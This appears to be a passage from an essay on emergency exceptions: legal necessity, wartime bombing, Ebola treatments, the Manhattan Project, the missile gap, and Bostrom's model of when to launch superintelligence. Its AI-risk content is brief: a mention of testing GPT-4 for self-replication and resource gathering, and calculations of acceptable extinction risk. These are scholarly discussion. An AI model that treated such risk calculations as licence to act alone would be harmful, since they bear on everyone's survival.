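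Dudley and Stephens might have gone free under that comparison of harms, since one death probably saved three people. Under the Code, a defendant's sincere belief can establish that the act seemed necessary, but the court decides whether the harm avoided was greater than the harm caused.

The Code is also more lenient than Article 25 towards people who caused the emergency themselves. Suppose a camper carelessly starts a forest fire, then burns a neighbour's field as a firebreak to save a village. The camper can still plead necessity to a charge of deliberately burning the field, but not to an offence that requires only carelessness. The Code therefore allows the rescue while still punishing the carelessness. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who caused a danger should lose the right to avert it.

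English law has since made at least one narrow exception to *Dudley*. In *Re A* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins against their parents' wishes, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker twin. Without the operation, both would have died within months, and the weaker twin could not have survived under any circumstances. The judges confined their reasoning to cases of that kind.

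### War and "supreme emergency"

The laws of war leave even less room for necessity than criminal law does. *Necessity defence*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that these laws are meant for emergencies. A state therefore can't set one aside by pleading an emergency, unless the rule itself allows it.

The philosopher Michael Walzer nevertheless defends an ethical exception. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a political community may deliberately attack enemy civilians in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. A country about to lose a province, or to have its government replaced, doesn't qualify, however close defeat is. Walzer thinks Nazism did qualify because its victory would have meant the massacre or enslavement of whole peoples.

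Walzer's main example is the British bombing of Germany. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no other great power on its side, and Churchill believed that only bombers could win the war. Orders at first required crews to identify particular targets, but in November 1940 Bomber Command was told to aim at the centre of a city. Walzer thinks this could be defended, with hesitation, for as long as a German victory seemed likely and nothing else could prevent it.

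On Walzer's account, the bombing of cities stopped being justified long before it ended. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the United States entered the war that December. By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that these new allies had given Britain other ways to win. Walzer concludes that Britain should have stopped bombing cities then. Instead the campaign grew. It killed roughly 300,000 Germans, most of them after the emergency was over. In February 1945, with the war nearly won, British and American bombers destroyed the centre of Dresden, killing up to 25,000 people, according to a later commission of historians.

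Even the early raids look doubtful when judged by what they could achieve. In August 1941 an official study, the Butt Report, found that only a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. This inaccuracy helps explain why Britain aimed at whole cities, but it was not evidence that killing the inhabitants would prevent defeat. Walzer accepts that the decision was a gamble, in which leaders committed a definite crime for a chance of preventing an immeasurable evil. But if the evil is immeasurable, any chance of preventing it seems to be enough. Walzer could reply that leaders must still have good reason to expect success, but this weakens his case for 1940, when they had little evidence that the bombing would succeed.

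G. E. M. Anscombe rejected any such exception in *Mr Truman's Degree* (1956), a pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour the president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. She held that killing the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. Walzer agrees that such killing remains wrong, but he thinks leaders in a supreme emergency must override the victims' rights and bear the guilt. Some readers find this incoherent, since people can hardly be guilty of doing what they ought to do. But a justified act can leave obligations to the people it harms, as flooding a village for a reservoir does, although Britain could not compensate the people it killed.

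C. A. J. Coady (2004), in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, asks why only states should have this licence. Like Lord Coleridge, Walzer does not allow an individual to kill bystanders in self-defence. He allows a political community to do so because it carries a way of life from one generation to the next. But a stateless people facing destruction, or an armed group that claims to speak for it, could say the same. Coady fears that many others would then claim the exception falsely, and prefers to have none.

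Walzer's best answer is that his conditions exclude most of the cases in which leaders would like to use them. For example, he refuses to excuse the bombing of Hiroshima, because Japan in 1945 posed no threat comparable to Nazism and the United States could have sought less than unconditional surrender. This shows that a careful philosopher can apply the rule strictly thirty years later. A frightened cabinet might not, and Britain's did not stop bombing German cities in 1942.

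### Unproven treatments in an epidemic

On 11 August 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a panel to consider whether doctors could give Ebola patients drugs that nobody had properly tested in humans. The outbreak in West Africa had killed about a thousand people by then and would kill more than 11,000. There was no proven treatment, and the panel agreed that offering unproven ones was ethical in these circumstances, provided patients were free to choose and gave informed consent. It added that doctors had a moral duty to collect and share the results, and researchers had a duty to test the treatments in the best trials possible.

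WHO turned this decision into a fuller set of conditions in *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016). Doctors may use an unproven treatment outside a trial only when an outbreak has a high death rate, no proven treatment exists and a trial cannot start immediately. They need preliminary evidence of safety and benefit, at least from laboratory or animal studies, and a qualified scientific committee must find that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. National authorities and an ethics committee must approve, and the patient must consent. Doctors must have the resources to limit the risks, and they must monitor the results and share them promptly. Emergency use must not delay research, and in its revised guidance of 2022 WHO calls for a move to trials as soon as possible.

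The history of ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, shows why that last requirement matters. Nobody had given the drug to a person before 2014. *Reversion of advanced Ebola virus disease in nonhuman primates with ZMapp* (Qiu et al., 2014) reported that all 18 infected monkeys given the drug survived, including some treated as late as five days after infection. Seven people received ZMapp in 2014, and five survived. But some of the seven had intensive care in American or European hospitals, so their survival revealed little about the drug's effect.

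A trial then compared ZMapp with ordinary care. The PREVAIL II Writing Group (2016), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of ZMapp for Ebola Virus Infection*, reported that 8 of the 36 patients given the drug died (22%), compared with 13 of the 35 who did not receive it (37%). The researchers calculated a 91% probability that ZMapp helped, below the 97.5% they had required in advance. They could not find enough patients to continue because the epidemic was ending.

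During the next large outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, doctors used ZMapp and three other treatments under WHO's emergency conditions for a few months before a trial was ready. *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Ebola Virus Disease Therapeutics* (Mulangu et al., 2019) then compared all four. About half the patients who received ZMapp died, as did 53% of those who received remdesivir, an antiviral drug. The other two drugs, both made from antibodies, had death rates of 35% and 34%. If doctors had kept using ZMapp because the early signs were good, about 15 more patients in every hundred would have died than with either of the better drugs.

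All four treatments had looked promising in animals and had entered use in the same way. Emergency use therefore gave patients early access to two good treatments and two that did much less well, but it could not show doctors which were which. Some doctors had argued in 2014 that assigning dying patients to ordinary care for the sake of a comparison was cruel. The trial in Congo largely avoided this problem by giving every patient one of the four drugs, but this meant it could not show whether ZMapp was better than nothing.

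### How the rules compare

| | Article 25 | Model Penal Code | Supreme emergency | WHO emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Grave peril to an essential interest | Greater harm than the law exists to prevent | Massacre or enslavement of a people | Outbreak with a high death rate |
| Urgency | Peril is near, or distant but certain | No separate condition | Peril is near | A trial can't start immediately |
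| Alternatives | No lawful one, even at higher cost | Act believed necessary | No other way to avoid defeat | No proven treatment |
| Prospect | Act must protect the interest | Harm avoided must be greater | A gamble may be enough | Preliminary evidence and expert review |
| Entitlement | No serious harm to others' essential interests | No consent needed | No consent needed, but guilt remains | Consent and independent approval |
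| Self-made emergency | Substantial contribution bars the plea | Bars some defences only | No separate condition | Not relevant to the patient |
| End of the licence | When the peril ends | When the act is no longer necessary | When another way to win appears | When a trial can start |

All four rules require both a serious danger and some reason to think that the ordinary options are inadequate. Under three of them, the permission also ends when a definite change in circumstances occurs, such as the end of a financial crisis or the start of a trial, and people must then return to the normal rule. The Model Penal Code has less need of such a limit because it is usually applied to a single act that is already over.

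The rules differ most in how they treat outsiders, meaning people who bear the risk but do not share the danger. Under WHO's conditions, the risk falls mainly on a patient who has agreed to it and may benefit. Article 25 lets a state impose losses on others, as Argentina did on its investors, but not seriously harm their essential interests. The Code would let someone flood the farm to save the town, and Walzer would let a government kill foreign civilians.

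Lawyers worry that states will abuse even the limited permission in Article 25. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* says the risk is high because a state can use necessity to violate the rights of states that had no part in causing the danger. It quotes James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the articles, as placing the plea at the "outer edge" of what international law tolerates.

Of these rules, the one for supreme emergencies permits the most harm to outsiders and has the least supervision. Committees review an experimental drug before a patient receives it. A criminal court reviews a plea of necessity after the act, and an international tribunal may do so years later, if at all. In a supreme emergency, the government at war judges for itself whether the harm is necessary. Lord Coleridge objected in the lifeboat case to letting those who benefit from a killing make that judgment.

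### When the risk falls on everyone

Article 25 comes closest to covering a risk to all of humanity, because it protects the essential interests of the international community as a whole. Suppose a country of ten million people faces certain destruction, and its government can prevent this only by running an experiment that has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. On average, the experiment would kill 80 million people to save ten million. If the chance were 0.1%, the average death toll would be eight million, and going ahead would be better on a simple count of lives. The rest of the world would still bear the risk for no benefit. It is hard to think of a more essential interest than humanity's survival, but Article 25 does not specify how probable a harm must be before risking it counts as a serious impairment.

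The neighbouring rule on distress is no clearer. Under Article 24, as the International Law Commission (2001) drafted it, someone such as a pilot may break a state's obligations to save the people on board, unless the act is "likely to create a comparable or greater peril". An act with a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth might be allowed if "peril" means the disaster itself, because the disaster is not likely, but it plainly would not be if "peril" means exposure to danger. The second reading is more sensible and fits the International Court of Justice's remark that "peril" evokes the idea of risk. But people who write rules for ships and aircraft have little reason to consider such a case.

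Judges have been reluctant to go further. In a 1996 opinion that Sloane lists among modern necessity arguments, the International Court of Justice did not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake. Even that question concerned the survival of one state rather than everyone.

A risk to everyone is easier to defend when it averts a danger to everyone than when it saves one country or company. Nobody is then entirely an outsider, and humanity looks more like the heart patient deciding on surgery. The comparison is imperfect, because people face different dangers, stand to gain different amounts and cannot all be asked for their consent.

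Many of the safeguards in these rules also assume that somebody will survive. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. Dudley and Stephens had to answer to a court, and Ebola doctors had to report what happened to their first patients so that others could do better. None of this is possible after an act that kills everyone. If the ordinary conditions are to apply to such an act, somebody other than the person proposing it has to check them beforehand, as WHO's committees do. Such an act also can't be tried on a few people first, whereas doctors could give ZMapp to seven people before they gave it to hundreds.

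## How can a false or expired emergency be recognised?

American scientists tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Many of them had joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, because they feared that Germany would get it first. That fear was reasonable in 1942 but groundless by 1945. In the late 1950s, American leaders rushed to catch up with a Soviet missile force that barely existed. Most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger, so checking for dishonesty isn't enough to recognise a false emergency.

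### When the danger passes and the work continues

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. They did, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war.

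By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rule one out while any evidence suggested otherwise. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was speaking to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

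The physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, to help deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that when it became evident in late 1944 that the German bomb effort had failed, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the only scientist to leave the project for this reason.

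Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they were staying to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others feared for their careers. By Rotblat's account, Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb was also meant to subdue the Soviet Union.

Ending the war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue building the bomb, but it was a new reason. Japan was not about to build a bomb, so the Americans no longer needed their own as a deterrent. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if Japan became the target. Anyone who wanted to use the bomb there had to show again that the danger was grave enough and that nothing safer would avert it. Walzer makes a similar demand of Britain, which he thinks lost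 its justification for bombing cities when it gained powerful allies. If people keep finding new reasons for the same plan, the original emergency has probably expired.

### The risk of setting fire to the air

Some of the physicists had also worried that the bomb might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) reproduces an interview in which Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalls working through the problem and finding this incredibly unlikely. He later called the idea "absolute nonsense". But Bethe (1946) had described public concern about it as "very well taken", and thought physicists needed to examine the possibility in great detail.

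Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague calculated whether a nuclear bomb could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation removes it. Where the physicists were unsure of a value, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. Even so, radiation removed energy faster than fusion produced it at every temperature they considered. Heating enough air to start the reaction would also have required a far bigger bomb than any they were planning.

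Häggström points out that their report nevertheless ended by saying that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was "highly desirable". He compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed. OpenAI released the model anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to the bomb's designers, because the surviving report dates from 1946, a year after the test, and Bethe insisted that they had settled the question beforehand.

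The best-known number in this story may be made up. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe replied in the 1970s that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible.

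Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no calculation that might have produced the figure. Bethe suggested to him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future.

If Compton did set that limit, he accepted a risk equivalent to about 7,000 deaths on average, since the world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1945. Buck also quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, so he was apparently weighing the risk against a Nazi victory. The Nazis had lost by the day of the test. A risk limit chosen in an emergency needs to be reconsidered when that emergency ends, even if the estimated risk hasn't changed.

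### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the first satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have so many more long-range missiles that it could destroy most American bombers on the ground. A government commission warned of a coming "year of maximum danger". The journalist Fred Kaplan, speaking at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, believed the commission meant 1961.

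The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record what each part of the American government had forecast in 1960. The table compares these forecasts with later American estimates of how many launchers were ready for use.

| Date | Army and Navy forecast | CIA forecast | Air Force forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
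| Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

Even the lowest forecast for 1961 was more than twelve times too high. The later figures come from the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) and leave out launchers at the Soviet test range.

The forecasts rank in the order we would expect from the interests of those who made them. More Soviet missiles meant more money for American bombers and missiles, and most of that money would go to the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, so they had some reason to prefer a low number. But these interests can't explain why everyone was wrong in the same direction. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird also blame Soviet secrecy and deception. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and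 CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

Analysts also gave too little weight to what they failed to find. In April 1960 a group under an Army intelligence officer reported that the only operational launch site was the test range. That August the intelligence agencies' forecasts still ranged from 200 to 700 launchers by mid-1963, although the agencies admitted that they couldn't positively identify any operational site elsewhere. In a footnote to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistic over-estimates.

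A failed search rarely proves that something isn't there, but it should change the odds. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a large missile force exists, and a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting one. If the survey finds nothing, the chance that the force exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

If a second independent survey of the same quality also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4%. Someone who is still as worried as before either thinks the surveys provided almost no evidence or hasn't taken their results into account.

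The predicted danger also changed form when evidence contradicted it. According to Kaplan, American analysts first predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers by 1961. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be producing nearly that many. Other analysts concluded that the Soviet Union must have chosen to build missiles instead, and they kept the figure of 500. The prediction seems to have rested on a belief about what Soviet leaders wanted, which evidence about factories couldn't change.

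Photographs from new spy satellites settled the question. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Bird and Bird conclude that by then the gap favoured the United States, and probably had since 1959.

John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, defended his position by saying that in an age of uncertainty he would rather "err on the side of security". But extra missiles carried a danger of their own. The historian Timothy Naftali has said that Soviet documents show leaders who feared an American attack, and an American build-up could only make that fear worse. The same problem arises whenever rivals treat each other's precautions as threats, as AI developers may do.

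### Losses, and leaders with nothing to lose

People can also feel desperate because of how somebody describes their options. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme.

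Another group chose between the same programmes, described differently. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so either choice is defensible, but a change of wording is a poor reason to switch.

The effect is real but probably smaller than it first appeared. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at 36 sites, found the effect again among more than 6,000 people, but at about half its original size. In other experiments the effect largely disappeared when researchers described the certain option in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. Some people may have understood "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

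Anyone who presents a risky plan as the only escape from a loss should also be able to present it as a gamble with what people still have. If people support the plan only under the first description, the sense of emergency comes from the wording. A tenant who will lose their home without another €100 faces a real emergency, because describing the rent differently won't stop the eviction.

A leader may face a real emergency that the public does not share. In a 1994 paper on war, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke modelled citizens who can remove a leader whose war goes badly, but who know less than the leader about how it is going. In the model, a leader who expects to lose office if the fighting stops has a reason to continue, even when the country would do better to settle. Downs and Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection".

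For example, suppose a president can end a losing war by giving up one province. Fighting on offers a 20% chance of keeping the whole country and an 80% chance of losing three provinces. The country would lose 2.4 provinces on average by fighting on, so it should settle. But voters will keep the president only after a victory. Fighting on raises the president's chance of staying in office from zero to 20%, while the country can expect to lose more territory.

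If the president instead had a 30% chance of surviving a settlement, the president's own interest would favour peace, even though nothing about the war had changed. To detect this kind of gamble, we can ask whether a successor with a secure job would make the same choice. Harsher punishment for failure may deter leaders from starting bad wars, but it also gives those who are already losing a stronger reason to keep going.

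*War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans's study of how leaders' fears for their own future affect the length of wars, offers some support for this idea. Goemans argues that Germany's leaders in the First World War raised their demands as their prospects worsened, because only a great victory could protect them from upheaval at home. Other motives could explain the same decisions, and leaders rarely record that they are sacrificing the country to stay in power. So a leader's incentives are a reason to have someone else check the claim of emergency, but they don't show that it is false.

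### Real emergencies met too slowly

Too much doubt about whether an emergency is real also kills people. Guinea reported the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the outbreak was out of control. WHO waited until 8 August to declare an international emergency. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 called the delay "significant and unjustifiable". The Associated Press reported that senior officials had considered a declaration in June, but worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies.

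It is hard to say how many deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented, since a declaration doesn't itself treat patients. But waiting for certainty was a mistake, because the first steps risked little harm compared with the danger. Suppose a response does harm C whether or not the emergency is real, and prevents harm H if it is. The response is worthwhile when the probability of a real emergency is greater than C/H. If sending doctors and equipment does one unit of harm and could prevent a hundred, any probability above 1% is enough. A response that does 60 units of harm on average to prevent the same hundred requires a probability above 60%.

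Evidence that justifies raising an alarm may be much too weak to justify a desperate act. In 1942 the Americans had good reason to investigate a bomb and find out what Germany was doing, even though Compton was guessing, but they needed better evidence for each more dangerous step. A government that treats every warning as either false or a justification for anything will respond too slowly to some and too violently to others.

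### Tests to set before acting

The most useful test is to ask those who claim an emergency what observation would convince them that it was over. If nothing would, their claim deserves very little weight. For Rotblat, evidence that Germany had given up on the bomb was enough. Groves wanted every doubtful report "explained away", which could hardly happen before Germany's defeat. For the missile gap, analysts could have agreed how much of the Soviet Union they had to photograph, and how few missile sites they had to find, before they would abandon the high forecasts.

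People should also choose in advance which findings will make them stop or continue, because results are easy to reinterpret once they are known. In experiments published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that setting minimum targets in advance made people less willing to keep investing in a failing course of action. The researchers in the first ZMapp trial had fixed their standard of proof beforehand, so they could not claim success when a promising result fell short of it. A threshold set in advance can still be badly chosen, as Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would have been, since it had no calculation behind it.

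An outside judge is useful when the people who propose an act stand to gain from it. Kent describes how, before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it could create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to rule this out, but they also claimed that the Moon's long survival was reassuring enough by itself. On some assumptions, it showed only that the risk was below about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them.

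Kent wants experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and wants limits on acceptable risk to be agreed beforehand. His own intervention shows why timing matters. As he understands it, the American government had approved the collider partly because of the original claims, and he knew of no attempt to seek new approval after the physicists revised them.

An independent forecast can still be badly wrong if there is little evidence behind it. In 1960 the CIA had less to gain from a high missile forecast than the Air Force did, but its figure for 1961 was nearly forty times too high. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, the agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The later estimate of 105 to 120 fell within that range. The Air Force had seen the same photographs but dissented, predicting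 about 250.

Expiry dates on emergency powers have a mixed record. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than forty years. Argentina's government also kept extending its emergency law after the crisis had passed. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years, as Parliament had planned. A deadline does little if officials can extend it with a signature, and works better if they have to prove the danger again to someone who can refuse the extension.

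When an act is irreversible, these limits have to apply to the permission rather than the act. For instance, Roosevelt could have made his approval of the bomb lapse if Germany surrendered. His successor, Harry Truman, might still have ordered the test in July 1945, but his advisers would first have had to argue for the bomb as a weapon against Japan.

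## Do ageing and other threats make superintelligence urgent?

The deaths said to make superintelligence urgent are easy to confirm. Bostrom counts 170,000 a day as a harm of waiting, or 62 million a year, most of them from age-related and other medical causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

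Whether deaths from ageing and other threats justify hurrying to build superintelligence depends on how much safer a later launch would be and on whose lives count.

### The highest risk worth taking

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

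Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The general rule is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Here m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. In the example, m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400, and q0 equals q1.

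The 97% depends heavily on the assumption that ageing stops. If success gave people 60 more years instead of the 40 they would otherwise have, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom calculates that it would rise to 67% if life after the launch were twice as good as life today, and to 93% if it were ten times as good.

All these figures compare launching now with never launching. They can't show that launching now is better than launching in five years.

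### What changes the launch date

Bostrom finds the best date with a model much like Binder's, but he counts years of life and uses each person's ordinary chance of dying as the background risk. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of death each year, far above the usual estimates of the yearly risk of human extinction. This is why his model favours such early launches.

Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that each year of safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk. The best wait is then eight months. It rises to more than nine years if the starting risk is 50%, and falls to zero if the starting risk is 5%. As in Binder's model, slow safety progress also favours an immediate launch. If each year of work removed only 1% of the remaining risk, launching immediately would be best even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

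The table shows how the best wait changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and safety work still removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Assumption | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
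| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Giving less weight to later years favours a later launch, because most of the benefit lies centuries away while a failed launch would kill people now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%. A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, because people spend each year of waiting in a worse life. But even if life became ten times as good, the best wait for a starting risk of 50% would still be about four years, since people would want to be sure of reaching that life.

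Risk aversion has a small effect here partly because Bostrom assumes so little of it. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He uses a curve from health economics on which 1,400 years of life are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which many people would surely refuse too.

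Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In one of his examples, this work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, then slows to 5% and eventually 2%. About half the risk disappears in the first sixteen months. If the system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would last sixteen months.

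Suppose the system is five years away, and research before it arrives removes only 5% of the risk each year. If developers could skip those five years, they should, and then pause for sixteen months. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It relies on safety research going much faster once the system exists, which he assumes rather than measures. If the research went just as fast beforehand, there would be less reason to hurry. If developers hurried but then failed to pause, they would face the danger sooner, without the research meant to reduce it.

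Safety tests let people choose when to launch based on what they learn, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, they start by treating risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. They run another test each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and the chance of failing the test equals the risk at that moment. In the example of a system that exists today, people following the best policy wait an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

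In that example, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. When later safety progress is faster, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the risk from 15% to 17%. Such tests mainly separate terrible systems from those that aren't obviously terrible. They don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so even the best policy can end in a launch with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

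Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward. He doesn't calculate dates for this, but his formula shows how much the best date can vary with life expectancy. Suppose the starting risk is 40% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Someone who can expect to live another ten years would do best with an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left would do best to wait between ten and eleven years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

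If a life of about seventy years is already complete, the launch of superintelligence should come later, because old people would gain little from living longer and a failed launch would take more from the young. Bostrom rejects the idea that such a life is complete. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued their remaining time, but they weren't asked whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more of it.

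### Too many deaths in the model

The 2.5% death rate is too high; the actual rate is about 0.8% a year. In a population of eight billion, 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, or more than half a million a day, which is over three times the 170,000 that Bostrom reports. An average of 40 years left to live doesn't mean that one person in forty dies each year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die much later.

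This matters because the number of people who die before the launch is almost all that counts in the basic model. A successful launch would make an 80-year-old young again, so an 80-year-old who dies before it loses the same 1,400 years as a child who does. If we replace 2.5% with 0.8% and change nothing else, the best wait for a 20% starting risk rises from eight months to nearly eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

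Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, which are meant to illustrate general patterns. But this simplification also affects the pattern, because it triples the apparent loss from a short delay, and the case for urgency depends on that loss.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom says that his analysis covers only the interests of people who already exist and does not on its own support any particular policy. He also sets aside matters such as the moral status of digital minds.

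Critics reply that the argument depends mostly on counting only people who already exist. Under the now-or-never rule, people in 1800 should have accepted a 90% chance of extinction in return for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, because their average life expectancy would have risen to 140 years. Probably nobody born since would have existed, and the rule would have given that loss no weight. This moral problem remains even though nobody in 1800 could have offered a real chance of living so long, because that fact affects only the prospect of success.

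Bostrom replies to such critics that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it after weighing everything. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. This is a fair defence of the research. It also means that anyone who cites the paper as showing that superintelligence is urgent first needs to give a reason to ignore future people, or at least count them for very little.

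In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the restriction a kind of deniability clause. He complains that Bostrom published this analysis first and postponed the one that includes future generations, although an early launch might leave nobody alive to read it. Another critic predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper loosely to support faster development, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

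Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the optimal wait before launching superintelligence in Bostrom's model. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the optimal wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader considered.

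As a rough estimate, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths, and each percentage point of extinction risk would result in 80 million deaths on average among people alive today. If only people alive today matter, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If future people matter too, and there would be ten of them for everyone alive today, each percentage point means 880 million lives lost on average, and a reduction of about 0.07 points is enough.

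There could be far more than ten. In 2013 Bostrom himself calculated that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential) by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By that reckoning, a reduction this small would justify more than a year and a half of delay. Häggström has long been uneasy about politicians taking such calculations literally, and he now has the same worry about the new ones.

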